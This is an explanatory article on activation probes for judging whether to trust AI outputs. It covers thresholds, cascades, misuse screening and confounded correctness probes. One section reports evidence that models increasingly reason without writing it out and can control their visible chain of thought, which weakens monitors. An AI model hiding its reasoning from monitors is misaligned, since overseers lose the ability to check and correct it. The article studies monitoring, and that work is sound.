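# Using internal model readouts to decide whether to trust or act on an AI output

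## What an internal readout is and why one might act on it

An internal readout is a score or description computed from the numbers inside a language model as it runs, rather than from the text it produces. A system can use the readout to decide whether to release an output, act on it, hold it back or send it for a closer check.

Suppose a hospital nurse asks an assistant built on a language model how much of an antibiotic to give a 70-kilogram patient with poor kidney function. The assistant answers 350 mg once a day and expresses no doubt. Before a pharmacy system turns the answer into an order, it receives another number, 0.31, which a small program has computed from the model's internal state and which is supposed to be the chance that the answer is wrong. The system could ignore this number and place the order, or hold the order and call a pharmacist. The sensible choice depends on where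 the number comes from and on what else the hospital could have consulted for the same money.

### From text to activations to a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a long list of numbers for each token and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's list into probabilities for what comes next, picks a token, and repeats the process. Llama 2-7b, an open model Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, so a sixty-token answer produces 1,920 activations, each several thousand numbers long.

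Engineers most often read a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples. To build one for the pharmacy, an engineer would collect a few thousand dosing answers from the same model and have pharmacists mark each as wrong (1) or right (0). She would then run the model over every answer and store the activations at one layer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a layer from the middle of Google's model. Other teams try several layers and keep whichever works best.

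An answer has many tokens, so she has to boil its activations down to a single list. Engineers call this pooling, and the plainest way to do it is to average. Call the averaged list x. A linear probe holds one weight for each number in x (together, the weights are w) and one offset b, the bias. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and the bias, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

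score = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This example uses three weights, though real probes have thousands. If x = (0.4, 1.2, 0.8), w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.8, then w·x = 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.4 = 0. Adding b gives −0.8, and the score is 0.31.

Training the probe means finding the w and b that make its scores fit the pharmacists' marks. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct mark. If the answer above was wrong, the penalty is −ln 0.31, about 1.17; if it was right, the penalty is −ln 0.69, about 0.37. A computer repeatedly adjusts w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, to reduce the total penalty over all the examples. Kramár and colleagues made a thousand passes over theirs.

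The labelled answers set a boundary in the space of activations, and the score reflects which side of that boundary a new answer falls on and how far from it. No step checks the new answer against a drug reference. The labels also determine what the score measures. If the pharmacists had sorted the answers into sincere and deceptive instead of right and wrong, the same arithmetic would have produced an honesty probe.

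Averaging a readout over all the tokens in an answer can hide a high score at one of them. In the dosing answer, the error may be in a single token, "350". Suppose w·x is 6 at that token and −1 at each of the other fifty-nine. The average is then about −0.88, close to the −1 it would be without that token. Kramár and colleagues had this problem with long prompts in which only a short stretch was harmful, so they designed probes that pick out the highest-scoring token instead of averaging. Their probes look for cyber-attack requests in the prompts users send to Gemini, so the findings apply directly to inputs and only by analogy to answers.

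Probes are appealing largely because they cost little to run. The model computes its activations anyway, and the probe adds very little work. Kramár and colleagues estimate that using a second language model to check every exchange could double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. Their best probes did roughly as well as language models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But only whoever runs the model can access its activations, so if the hospital rents the assistant from a vendor, it depends on the vendor for the score and for any account of how the vendor trained the probe.

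Linear probes are one of several related kinds of readout. A difference-of-means readout requires no fitting. It averages the activations of the wrong answers and those of the right answers, then uses the vector from one average to the other as w. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates the averaging with a three-neuron model, in which thoughts of cats in various contexts average out to [0.8, 0, 0.35]. Another kind of readout doesn't need anyone to mark answers right or wrong. The model answers the same question several times, and the score measures how widely its activations (also known as hidden states) vary between answers. Decoders turn an activation into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy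 of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description.

### What a readout competes with

The model's output contains several hints about whether the dose is right, so the pharmacy doesn't have to look inside the model. A hospital without access to the internals has to make do with these hints.

- Token probability is the probability that the model gave to the tokens it chose. If "350" had 0.95, the model had little else in play at that point; if it had 0.4, other doses were close. Multiplying over the whole answer is treacherous, because the product shrinks with length: ten tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.35, and sixty come to 0.002.
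- Stated confidence is whatever the assistant replies when the nurse asks how sure it is.
- The model can also judge its own answer. The system shows it the question and the dose and asks whether the dose is correct, yes or no. The probability of "yes" then serves as a score.
- Agreement between samples takes more computing. The system puts the same question ten times, and if seven answers give 350 mg and three give 200 mg, the spread is a warning. A model that makes the same mistake every time will pass.
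- Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text in which many current models work through a problem before they answer. A pharmacist or a second model can go through it and look for the line where the patient's kidneys dropped out of the calculation.

A score from any of these sources, internal or external, is useful only if the system acts differently when the score is high. The pharmacy system can release the answer and place the order. It can withhold the answer, or have the assistant abstain, so that the nurse learns that no reliable dose is available. It can retry with a fresh sample or with the drug's reference sheet added to the prompt. Or it can escalate to a pharmacist or a more expensive model. Thresholds determine which action follows from each range of scores. In a cascade, the system uses a readout that takes little compute to decide the clear cases and sends only the doubtful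 ones to the more expensive checker. Retrying needs some care because a system that keeps drawing new answers until one scores low is also unintentionally searching for wrong answers that the probe misses.

### The 2023 experiment

Proposals for a lie detector for AI go back at least to 2021. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran the experiment that later papers keep repeating. They trained a classifier that uses the activations a model computes while reading or writing a sentence to estimate the probability that the sentence is true.

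Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a little larger than a linear probe. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a sigmoid at the end. They worked with two open models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and trained a separate classifier on each of five layers, from the 16th to the 32nd, to see where the signal was best. They trained on sentences about five topics and tested on a topic they had left out, so that the classifier could not succeed just by learning one subject's vocabulary. A later re-implementation, in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), pools by keeping only the activation at the sentence's final token.

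On test sentences of which half were true and half false, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier labelled between 71% and 83% correctly on average, depending on the model, where guessing would get 50%. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of work on persuasion and deception, compares the 71% with 53% for a prompt that gave the model five worked examples and asked whether the sentence was true. The activations thus separated true from false sentences much better than the model's own replies did, and that gap is the original argument for using internal readouts. It is unclear how far the result carries over to current models, because both models in the experiment were small and the 53% baseline is barely better than guessing.

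Azaria and Mitchell also compared their classifier with the probability the model assigned to each sentence. That probability correlated somewhat with truth, but it also varied with the sentence's length and how common its words were, and they judged the classifier more reliable.

The word "lying" in the title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper is stronger than their labels can support. The labels recorded whether a sentence was true, but a model can produce a false sentence because it has the fact wrong, so a classifier that detects the error has not necessarily detected a lie. The classifier was also trained only on affirmative sentences. It had held up on an unfamiliar topic, but according to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2024 that it failed on negated sentences. One would hope that a classifier that can handle "Paris is the capital of France" could also handle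 "Paris is not the capital of France".

### Why interest grew in late 2026

For some years, the larger ambition in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, was to fully reverse-engineer a network. Probes seemed modest by comparison. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards methods that help directly with current problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, where the interpretability team now favours work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within six to eighteen months.

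One reason Lindsey gives is that written reasoning may be losing its value as evidence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) had recommended that developers monitor models' reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave, but conceded that some misbehaviour would slip through and that the opportunity might be fragile. Lindsey worries that more of a model's thinking now takes place without appearing in the text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and Lindsey adds that OpenAI reported the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra to be less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. He concludes that inspecting activations directly has become more urgent.

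The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, had published its own findings the day before. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which one can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that monitorability depends on and report that many are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. That claim is broader than Lindsey's. The monitors AISI has in mind typically review an agent's actions as well as its reasoning text (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

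AISI had been plainer about written reasoning in May. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises a report drawing on 25 expert interviews, lists text-based reasoning among the features of today's systems that may not last. The most extreme possibility is an architecture that does all its reasoning in its internal state and writes none of it down. The experts disagreed about whether such architectures will become dominant.

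OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) offers some idea of the mechanism. It measures how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, since a model that can do this can leave things out of the reasoning a monitor reads. It also measures how far a model can control what its written reasoning contains, which could let it keep the text looking harmless. Base models that predict text better did better without written reasoning, as did models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but takes them together as a sign that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

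This is decent evidence of a trend, since two leading developers and a public body with access to models before release agree on it. It is weaker evidence for internal readouts than it may appear. AISI's summary lists both text-based reasoning and human-interpretable internal representations as things future systems may lack, and AISI judges the emerging oversight methods not yet mature enough to make up for what is eroding. If written reasoning gets worse, a probe looks better by comparison, but its error rate does not change. Most of the concern in these documents is also about agents that misbehave rather than honest mistakes, such as getting a dose wrong, although AISI's primer includes mistakes among the things an overseer may need to detect.

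### The argument in five premises

The case for letting the pharmacy act on its 0.31 can be written out as an argument:

1. The model's activations carry information about the property of interest, in this case whether the dose is wrong.
2. The output does not already give that information as cheaply. If putting the question three times and comparing the replies catches the same errors at a price the hospital can afford, there is little reason to open the model up.
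3. The relation between activations and errors holds on the inputs that the system meets in use, and it goes on holding after people act on the signal. The pharmacists may have marked answers about adults, and then the children's ward starts using the assistant. Or the vendor retrains the model in a way that rewards low scores, and the scores fall while the errors stay.
4. Someone can turn the score into a probability that is good enough for the costs at stake. If about 31 of every 100 answers that score near 0.31 are wrong, the hospital can weigh a pharmacist's ten minutes against the harm of a bad dose. If the real figure is 5, or 60, that sum comes out wrong.
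5. The people and systems that act on the score give it the weight it has earned, no more and no less.

Therefore the score should have a say in what happens to the answer.

How many of these premises must hold depends on how the score will be used. If a hospital only uses it to sort the day's answers so that its pharmacist starts with the most doubtful, wrong answers must generally score higher than right ones, but the scores need not be accurate probabilities. Placing or blocking orders without human review depends on every premise in the list. The premise about the output is also easy to overstate. A readout may be useful even if it doesn't outperform token probability or repeated sampling, as long as it catches errors that they miss. The hospital can test this by checking whether decisions improve when it adds the probe to the signals it already has.

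The premises also call for different kinds of evidence. A labelled test set can support the claim that activations carry the information, and it can give some evidence that the score works as a probability on answers like those in the set. It can't show whether either result will hold for next month's questions. Testing on stored answers also can't establish how a tired pharmacist treats a low score at three in the morning. This matters because even an accurate probe can do harm if it persuades her to stop checking.

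## How a score becomes a decision

The probe estimated a 0.31 chance that the antibiotic answer was wrong, and so a 0.69 chance that it was right. Whether 0.69 is high enough to act on depends on how much the hospital would gain from a right answer and lose from a wrong one. If the score can be trusted as a probability, the hospital can calculate a threshold from those two amounts.

### When to trust an output

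An output is either right or wrong, and the system either trusts it or doesn't, so there are four possible results. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, give each result a value and compare the averages. If p is the chance that the output is right, trusting it is worth

p × (value of trusting a right output) + (1 − p) × (value of trusting a wrong output)

and not trusting it is worth

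p × (value of not trusting a right output) + (1 − p) × (value of not trusting a wrong output).

Only two differences matter from here on. U_ct is the net gain from trusting a right output, compared with not trusting it. U_ca is the net gain from not trusting a wrong output, compared with trusting it. Subtracting the second line from the first gives p × U_ct − (1 − p) × U_ca, so trusting is the better choice when

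p > U_ca / (U_ct + U_ca).

If a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 9 / (1 + 9) = 0.9, and the dosing answer's score is too low. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and the score is high enough. Subramani and colleagues illustrate the 0.9 case with an agent that trades shares, and the 0.5 case with a summary of papers for a course project.

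When the pharmacy doesn't trust an answer, it calls the pharmacist. Suppose her check costs £10 and always catches a wrong dose, and a wrong dose that reaches a patient costs £1,000 on average. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and the last is surely too low for a hospital. Trusting a right answer saves the check, so U_ct is £10. Checking a wrong answer prevents a £1,000 loss at a cost of £10, so U_ca is £990. The threshold is 990 / 1,000 = 0.99.

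Equivalently, placing the order without a check makes sense only if the chance of an error is below the cost of the check divided by the cost of the error, which is 1% here. If the pharmacist misses some wrong doses, checking is less valuable and the limit rises a little. This answer's 31% chance of error is still far above it, so she should check the order.

### What a flag is worth

Many systems reduce the probe's score to a yes-or-no flag. The chance that a flagged output is bad then depends heavily on how common bad outputs are overall.

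Take 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are bad, and a readout with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 160 of the 200 bad outputs. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 good ones, which is 490. Of the 650 flags, about a quarter are right. With base rate b, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are right is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

The readout is the same in every row of this table, and only the base rate differs.

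| Base rate | Bad outputs in 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

The bottom row may be unreliable, because researchers often test probes on sets that are half positive and half negative. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) makes positives rare in its training data, with as many as 1,750 ordinary emails and only a handful of spam, but its test sets are still half and half. AUROC is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the base rate. But anyone who expected the share of correct flags on such a test to hold in a hospital where 2% of answers are wrong would be badly misled.

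A readout can be worth using even when most of its flags are false. At a 2% base rate and the prices above, checking all 10,000 answers costs £100,000, and releasing them all unchecked costs £200,000 in bad doses. If the pharmacist checks only the 650 flagged answers, three in four of which are good, her time costs £6,500 and the 40 bad answers that the readout missed cost £40,000. The total is £46,500, less than half the cost of checking every answer.

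Now suppose that a bad dose costs £10,000. The 40 wrong answers that the readout misses would then cost £400,000, and the hospital should go back to checking everything. At £10 per check, checking is worthwhile when more than 0.1% of answers are wrong, and 0.43% of the unflagged answers are (40 in 9,350). Misses matter more than false alarms when errors are this expensive, although false alarms are the usual complaint about such detectors. With checks at £10, this readout improves the decision only if a bad dose costs between roughly £41 and £2,340. Below that range, the hospital may as well release every answer unchecked. Above it, even the unflagged answers should be checked.

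### Why AUROC does not settle it

A detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% describe a readout at one threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds in one number, which is convenient for comparing probes in a paper, but a deployed system uses only one or two thresholds.

Two readouts with the same AUROC can detect very different shares of bad outputs at a given false-alarm rate, as two invented examples show. The "alarm" scores 80% of bad outputs above every good output and scatters the other 20% at random among the good ones. The "filter" scores 80% of good outputs below every bad output and scatters the other 20% at random among the bad ones. Each has an AUROC of 0.9, because it orders 80% of good-bad pairs correctly and the rest at random. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the alarm detects 80% of bad outputs and the filter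 5%. At a rate of 20%, the alarm detects 84% and the filter detects all of them. A system that blocks orders automatically therefore needs something like the alarm, while one that only decides which answers a pharmacist can skip would do better with the filter.

A readout can rank every right output above every wrong one and still be useless at the threshold the stakes require. Subramani and colleagues imagine an estimator that gives every right output a probability of 0.75 and every wrong one 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 separates them without error, but a threshold of 0.9 rejects every output, even though the estimator's AUROC is 1. Subramani and colleagues propose scoring estimators from 0 to 1 by the value of the resulting decisions, which is closer to what a user needs. A high score can still be misleading, because an estimator that leads the user to reject every output scores 0.9 when the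 threshold is 0.9 and half the outputs are right.

A working system can also fail with almost no change in AUROC. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the underlying model with an updated version, leaving the probe and threshold unchanged. In the worst of 18 such comparisons on public models, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the comparisons.

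If an update raises every score by the same amount, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones as often as before, so AUROC doesn't change. But the threshold hasn't changed either, so harmless prompts that scored just below it now score above it. On the 9,800 good outputs in the example above, a change of that size would increase false flags from 99 to about 1,480, and reporting only AUROC would miss this increase.

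### Accepting some outputs and withholding the rest

Without a pharmacist to check the outputs it doesn't trust, a system can withhold them instead, which researchers call selective prediction. Coverage is the share of outputs the system accepts. Selective risk is the average loss among those accepted outputs, which is their error rate if every mistake counts the same. In the example, the system uses the readout to accept 9,350 of 10,000 outputs, so its coverage is 93.5%. Its selective risk is 0.43%, down from 2%.

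Risk and coverage mean little without each other. A stricter threshold usually lowers risk and always lowers coverage, and a strict enough threshold prevents all errors by stopping the system from answering at all.

A team that can't quantify the harm of an error can instead set a maximum error rate for the outputs it accepts. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to choose a threshold that meets it. The team starts with labelled examples not used in training. For each candidate threshold, it counts the accepted examples and the errors among them, then computes an upper limit that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed. It chooses the loosest threshold whose upper limit is no higher than the maximum.

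The upper limit matters because a small sample with no errors is only weak evidence that the error rate is low. To be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted answers is below 1%, a hospital needs 299 accepted examples with no errors. For 0.1%, it needs about 3,000, and a pharmacist has to label every one. Setting the threshold for high-stakes uses therefore takes far more labelled data than probe training, McKenzie-style or otherwise, would suggest. The guarantee covers only new questions drawn from the same mix as the labelled ones.

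In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), probes improved markedly after training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where they would be used. Thirty-two examples can be enough to improve a probe's ranking but are too few to verify an error rate of 1%.

A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate in one group. The 40 errors among 9,350 accepted answers might be 26 errors in 9,000 answers about adults and 14 in 350 answers about children. The error rate would then be 4% for the children's ward, although the hospital's overall rate is 0.43%. Salem and colleagues showed this kind of failure with multiple-choice questions and three small open models. After a moderate change in the mix of question groups, a single threshold exceeded the error budget for at least one group in 47% of their trials.

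Their remedy is to set separate thresholds for groups and subgroups. On one benchmark, this removed the violations for two of the models, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On another, one model withheld every answer. Their scores came from the models' output probabilities rather than activations, but the same arithmetic applies to any score.

### Two thresholds and a second checker

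A hospital with a pharmacist on call can release each answer, have the pharmacist check it, or withhold it. If q is the chance that the answer is wrong, releasing it costs q × £1,000 on average, and checking it costs £10. Withholding it costs nothing if it is wrong and, say, £50 of the nurse's time if it is right, so the average cost is (1 − q) × £50.

Releasing the answer is cheapest when q is below 1%, and withholding it is cheapest when (1 − q) × £50 is less than £10, which means q is above 80%. Between those thresholds, checking is cheapest, so the dosing answer, at 31%, goes to the pharmacist. A more expensive check narrows that range at both ends.

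This is the logic of a cascade, with a person or a larger model as the second stage. Kramár and colleagues write theirs with a probe score s and two thresholds, τ1 and τ2:

- if s ≤ τ1, pass the input;
- if τ1 < s < τ2, use the larger model's verdict;
- if s ≥ τ2, flag the input.

They also give a procedure for finding the thresholds. It first sends every case to the larger model, then reassigns cases to the probe from the two ends of the score range, where the probe is most certain. At each step, it reassigns cases from whichever end adds less error per call avoided. Sometimes the error goes down, because the probe is right about a case that the larger model gets wrong.

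The larger model in the second stage checks only the outputs that the probe flags, so improving that model cannot catch a bad output that scored below τ1. Like the filter in the earlier example, the first stage should therefore accept a high false-alarm rate in order to miss very few bad outputs, since a false alarm only leads to a second check.

### Screening for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested how well a probe on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, could detect high-stakes conversations. These are conversations in which what the model says or does could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. A monitoring system should look at them more closely, even if they contain no mistake or bad intention.

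Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the training examples. Its first attempts relied too heavily on telltale words, so the researchers had it invent situations first and then write user messages in a range of tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily. They tested on six existing datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations involving software tools, which GPT-4o also labeled.

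The probe read activations from layer 31 of 80. Using only the last token's activation worked poorly, because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Averaging across tokens worked well, and so did an attention probe, which learns a score for each token and how much weight to give that score. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 across the test datasets and performed about as well as monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

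By McKenzie and colleagues' formulas, an attention probe needs about 16 million arithmetic operations for a 1,000-token conversation, and a monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 trillion. This ratio is the "six orders of magnitude" in their abstract. The probe's count excludes computing the activations, which Llama does anyway.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. If 2% of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would detect 86 of the 200 and raise 98 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language-model monitors could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They recommend using the probe as a first stage, where a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40% may be tolerable and the probe detects far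 more high-stakes conversations.

Their cascade supports this. It sent the conversations with the least certain probe scores to a language-model monitor and averaged the two scores. Running one fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor on 40% of conversations gave the same performance as running it on all of them. The strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, still performed best overall, but the cascade came close with much less computing.

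One detail of that cascade would not work on real traffic. McKenzie and colleagues didn't trust the scores as probabilities, so they defined "least sure" as closest to the median score. Half the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the two classes. Where only 2% of conversations are high-stakes, the median conversation is an ordinary one, and the system would mostly double-check ordinary conversations. A team can easily fix this by centring the band on a higher score, but they need to know roughly what share of conversations are high-stakes.

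The AUROC probably also overstates the probe's performance a little, because McKenzie and colleagues dropped the cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or was unsure of from both the training and test data. Those cases would be the hardest for a monitor to classify. They also found some odd failures by hand. For example, the probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so once they deleted the word "emergency".

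### Screening requests to Gemini

The cyber-attack probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini 2.5 Flash address a narrower, higher-stakes problem. Most of the difficulty is in distinguishing attackers from programmers, students and security staff, who ask similar questions for legitimate reasons.

They chose thresholds by explicitly weighing the two kinds of error, much as the rule for trusting an output requires. A percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a percentage point of missed attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a single missed attack would still count as much as about 100 false alarms, because ordinary prompts would far outnumber attacks. They had previously given missed attacks a fifth of that weight. Under the earlier weighting, the probe design they favoured flagged about 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%,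 but it missed 17% of short attack prompts instead of 9%.

Long prompts caused the worst failures. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. Each test prompt placed a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99.13% of these attacks. An attention probe, which can in principle give the harmful tokens more weight, still missed 87.88%.

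Taking the highest-scoring token avoids that dilution, but in a million-token prompt, a stray high score on any one token can cause a false alarm. One probe built this way caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that computes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and then takes the highest average, so a single odd token can't trigger a flag but a short harmful passage still can. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts.

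| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention, trained on short prompts | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest token, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Training the attention probe on long prompts worked as well, but it made training 22 times as expensive. All of these probes could draw on the same activations. How they combined the tokens and what they were trained on made the difference between near-total failure and a usable detector, so a probe's failure on long inputs is poor evidence that the activations lack the information.

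Kramár and colleagues built a cascade that runs the selected probe first and sends some prompts on to a prompted copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending Flash about 8% of prompts (an appendix also gives the figure as 3%) produced a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. They report that a cascade could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

The evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the ranking. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the order of the methods. Much of the uncertainty comes from the probes' random starting points. The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the run that did best on validation data, and the best of another 100 runs might have been noticeably better or worse. They also drew the cost curves by varying thresholds on the test data, which may slightly favour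 the cascade, although they don't think this is a problem with only one parameter to vary.

### Probes in deployed products

Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. But the probes in their study monitor only requests, so they would be of little use to the pharmacy. The nurse's question is equally harmless whether the assistant then recommends the right dose or ten times that amount. Kramár and colleagues leave probes on the model's output to future research.

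*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's cascade for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors the whole exchange, including the answer as the model writes it, and suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. Because the first stage only escalates, the system can tolerate fairly frequent false alarms there. In an earlier version, which used a small language model as the first stage, that stage escalated about 10% of traffic.

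When an answer is scored before it is finished, one odd token could cause a harmless reply to be cut off. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw scores over a sliding window of tokens during training, which is similar to the Google team's solution for long prompts.

Anthropic ran the complete system in shadow mode, on real traffic but without affecting users, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Anthropic's previous system had refused 0.38%. The new system also used less than a fortieth of the computing needed to have a single large classifier read every exchange. This is the best available evidence that a probe can take part in decisions about live answers without disrupting users too often. The flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges got through, which would require a test with known harmful cases.

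The arrangement seems to have spread to other risks. The security vendor NeuralTrust reports that the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 5 use a probe to screen all traffic and escalate flagged conversations to a language-model classifier. NeuralTrust sells similar products, so it is not an ideal source, but the design it describes matches the one that Cunningham and colleagues published.

These systems all look for properties of the text. A cybersecurity expert can read a prompt and say whether it asks for an attack, and McKenzie and colleagues found that people largely agreed with GPT-4o about which conversations were high-stakes. Despite borderline cases, engineers can collect thousands of fairly reliable labels and check a probe against them. A wrong dose is harder to label because the sentence "350 mg once a day" looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so the labeler has to consult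 an outside source, such as a drug reference. Such a source isn't enough to label an answer as deceptive, because that label depends on what the model had represented as true when it wrote the answer.

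## What readouts of correctness track

A probe trained on the pharmacists' marks picks up whatever in the activations best separates the doses they marked wrong from the doses they marked right. That may not be correctness itself. Several other things usually accompany a right answer, and a probe that follows one of them can do almost as well on a test set. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- Correctness: the dose agrees with the drug reference.
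- Self-judgement: the model replies "yes" when someone shows it the dose and asks whether it is correct.
- Confidence: the model gives this dose a high probability, compared with other doses, as it answers.
- Difficulty: people, or the model itself over many attempts, often get the question wrong.

All four agree on a routine question. Each row of this table gives an invented case in which one differs from the other three.

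| Case | Correct? | Does the model judge it correct? | Confident? | Hard for people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dose is out of date, but the training text repeats it everywhere | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The dose is right, but the model replies "no" when asked | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The dose is right, but the model could as easily have written 0.35 g as 350 mg | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The dose is right, and few doctors could have worked it out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

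An out-of-date drug dose is the hardest case for any internal readout. Suppose the recommended dose changed recently, and thousands of older pages still give the previous figure. The model learned that figure the same way it learned the capital of France, and it may recall both in the same way. The activations may contain no sign that the answer is wrong, because the error comes from training text that no longer matches the world. A probe might still catch the error indirectly, for example if it has learned that this model is often wrong about kidney patients, but then it would also flag correct answers about them.

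Such errors limit what a readout can catch. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 answers were wrong and the false-alarm rate was 5%. If 50 of the 200 were learned falsehoods that look the same internally as right answers, the readout would flag them at the same 5% rate, catching two or three. Even if it caught all of the other 150, its detection rate would be only about 76%. Neither a larger training set nor asking the model again would raise that limit.

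### Wrong answers that the model endorses

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined how a correctness readout behaves when correctness and self-judgement disagree. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions whose answer was an actor's name, trying each question eight times. For each question with at least one right and one wrong answer, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu counted only replies where the probability of "yes" or of "no" was at least 0.7. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the model had seen the follow-up question.

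Lu then built difference-of-means readouts from the right and wrong answers in one subject and tested them on the other. The test used only the conflict cases, which are right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the readouts tended to score the wrong answers above the right ones, the reverse of what a readout of correctness should do. The AUROC for this reversed order ranged from 0.57 to 0.87.

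A readout built only from right and wrong labels can end up following the model's opinion, as a small invented example shows. Suppose correctness moves an activation by 1 along one direction (up if right, down if wrong), and self-judgement moves it by 2 along a perpendicular direction (up if the model endorses its answer, down if it rejects it). Suppose also that the model endorses 90% of its right answers and rejects 90% of its wrong ones. The average right answer is then at (1, 1.6) and the average wrong answer at (−1, −1.6). The readout's weights are the difference between these averages, (2, 3.2).

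| Answer | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right, endorsed | (1, 2) | 8.4 |
| Wrong, endorsed | (−1, 2) | 4.4 |
| Right, rejected | (1, −2) | −4.4 |
| Wrong, rejected | (−1, −2) | −8.4 |

The readout has an AUROC of 0.99 for correctness, but it scores the wrong answer above the right one in every conflict pair. With a threshold of zero, it also releases every wrong answer that the model endorses. An ordinary test set can't reveal this, because only 1% of its right-wrong pairs are conflict pairs.

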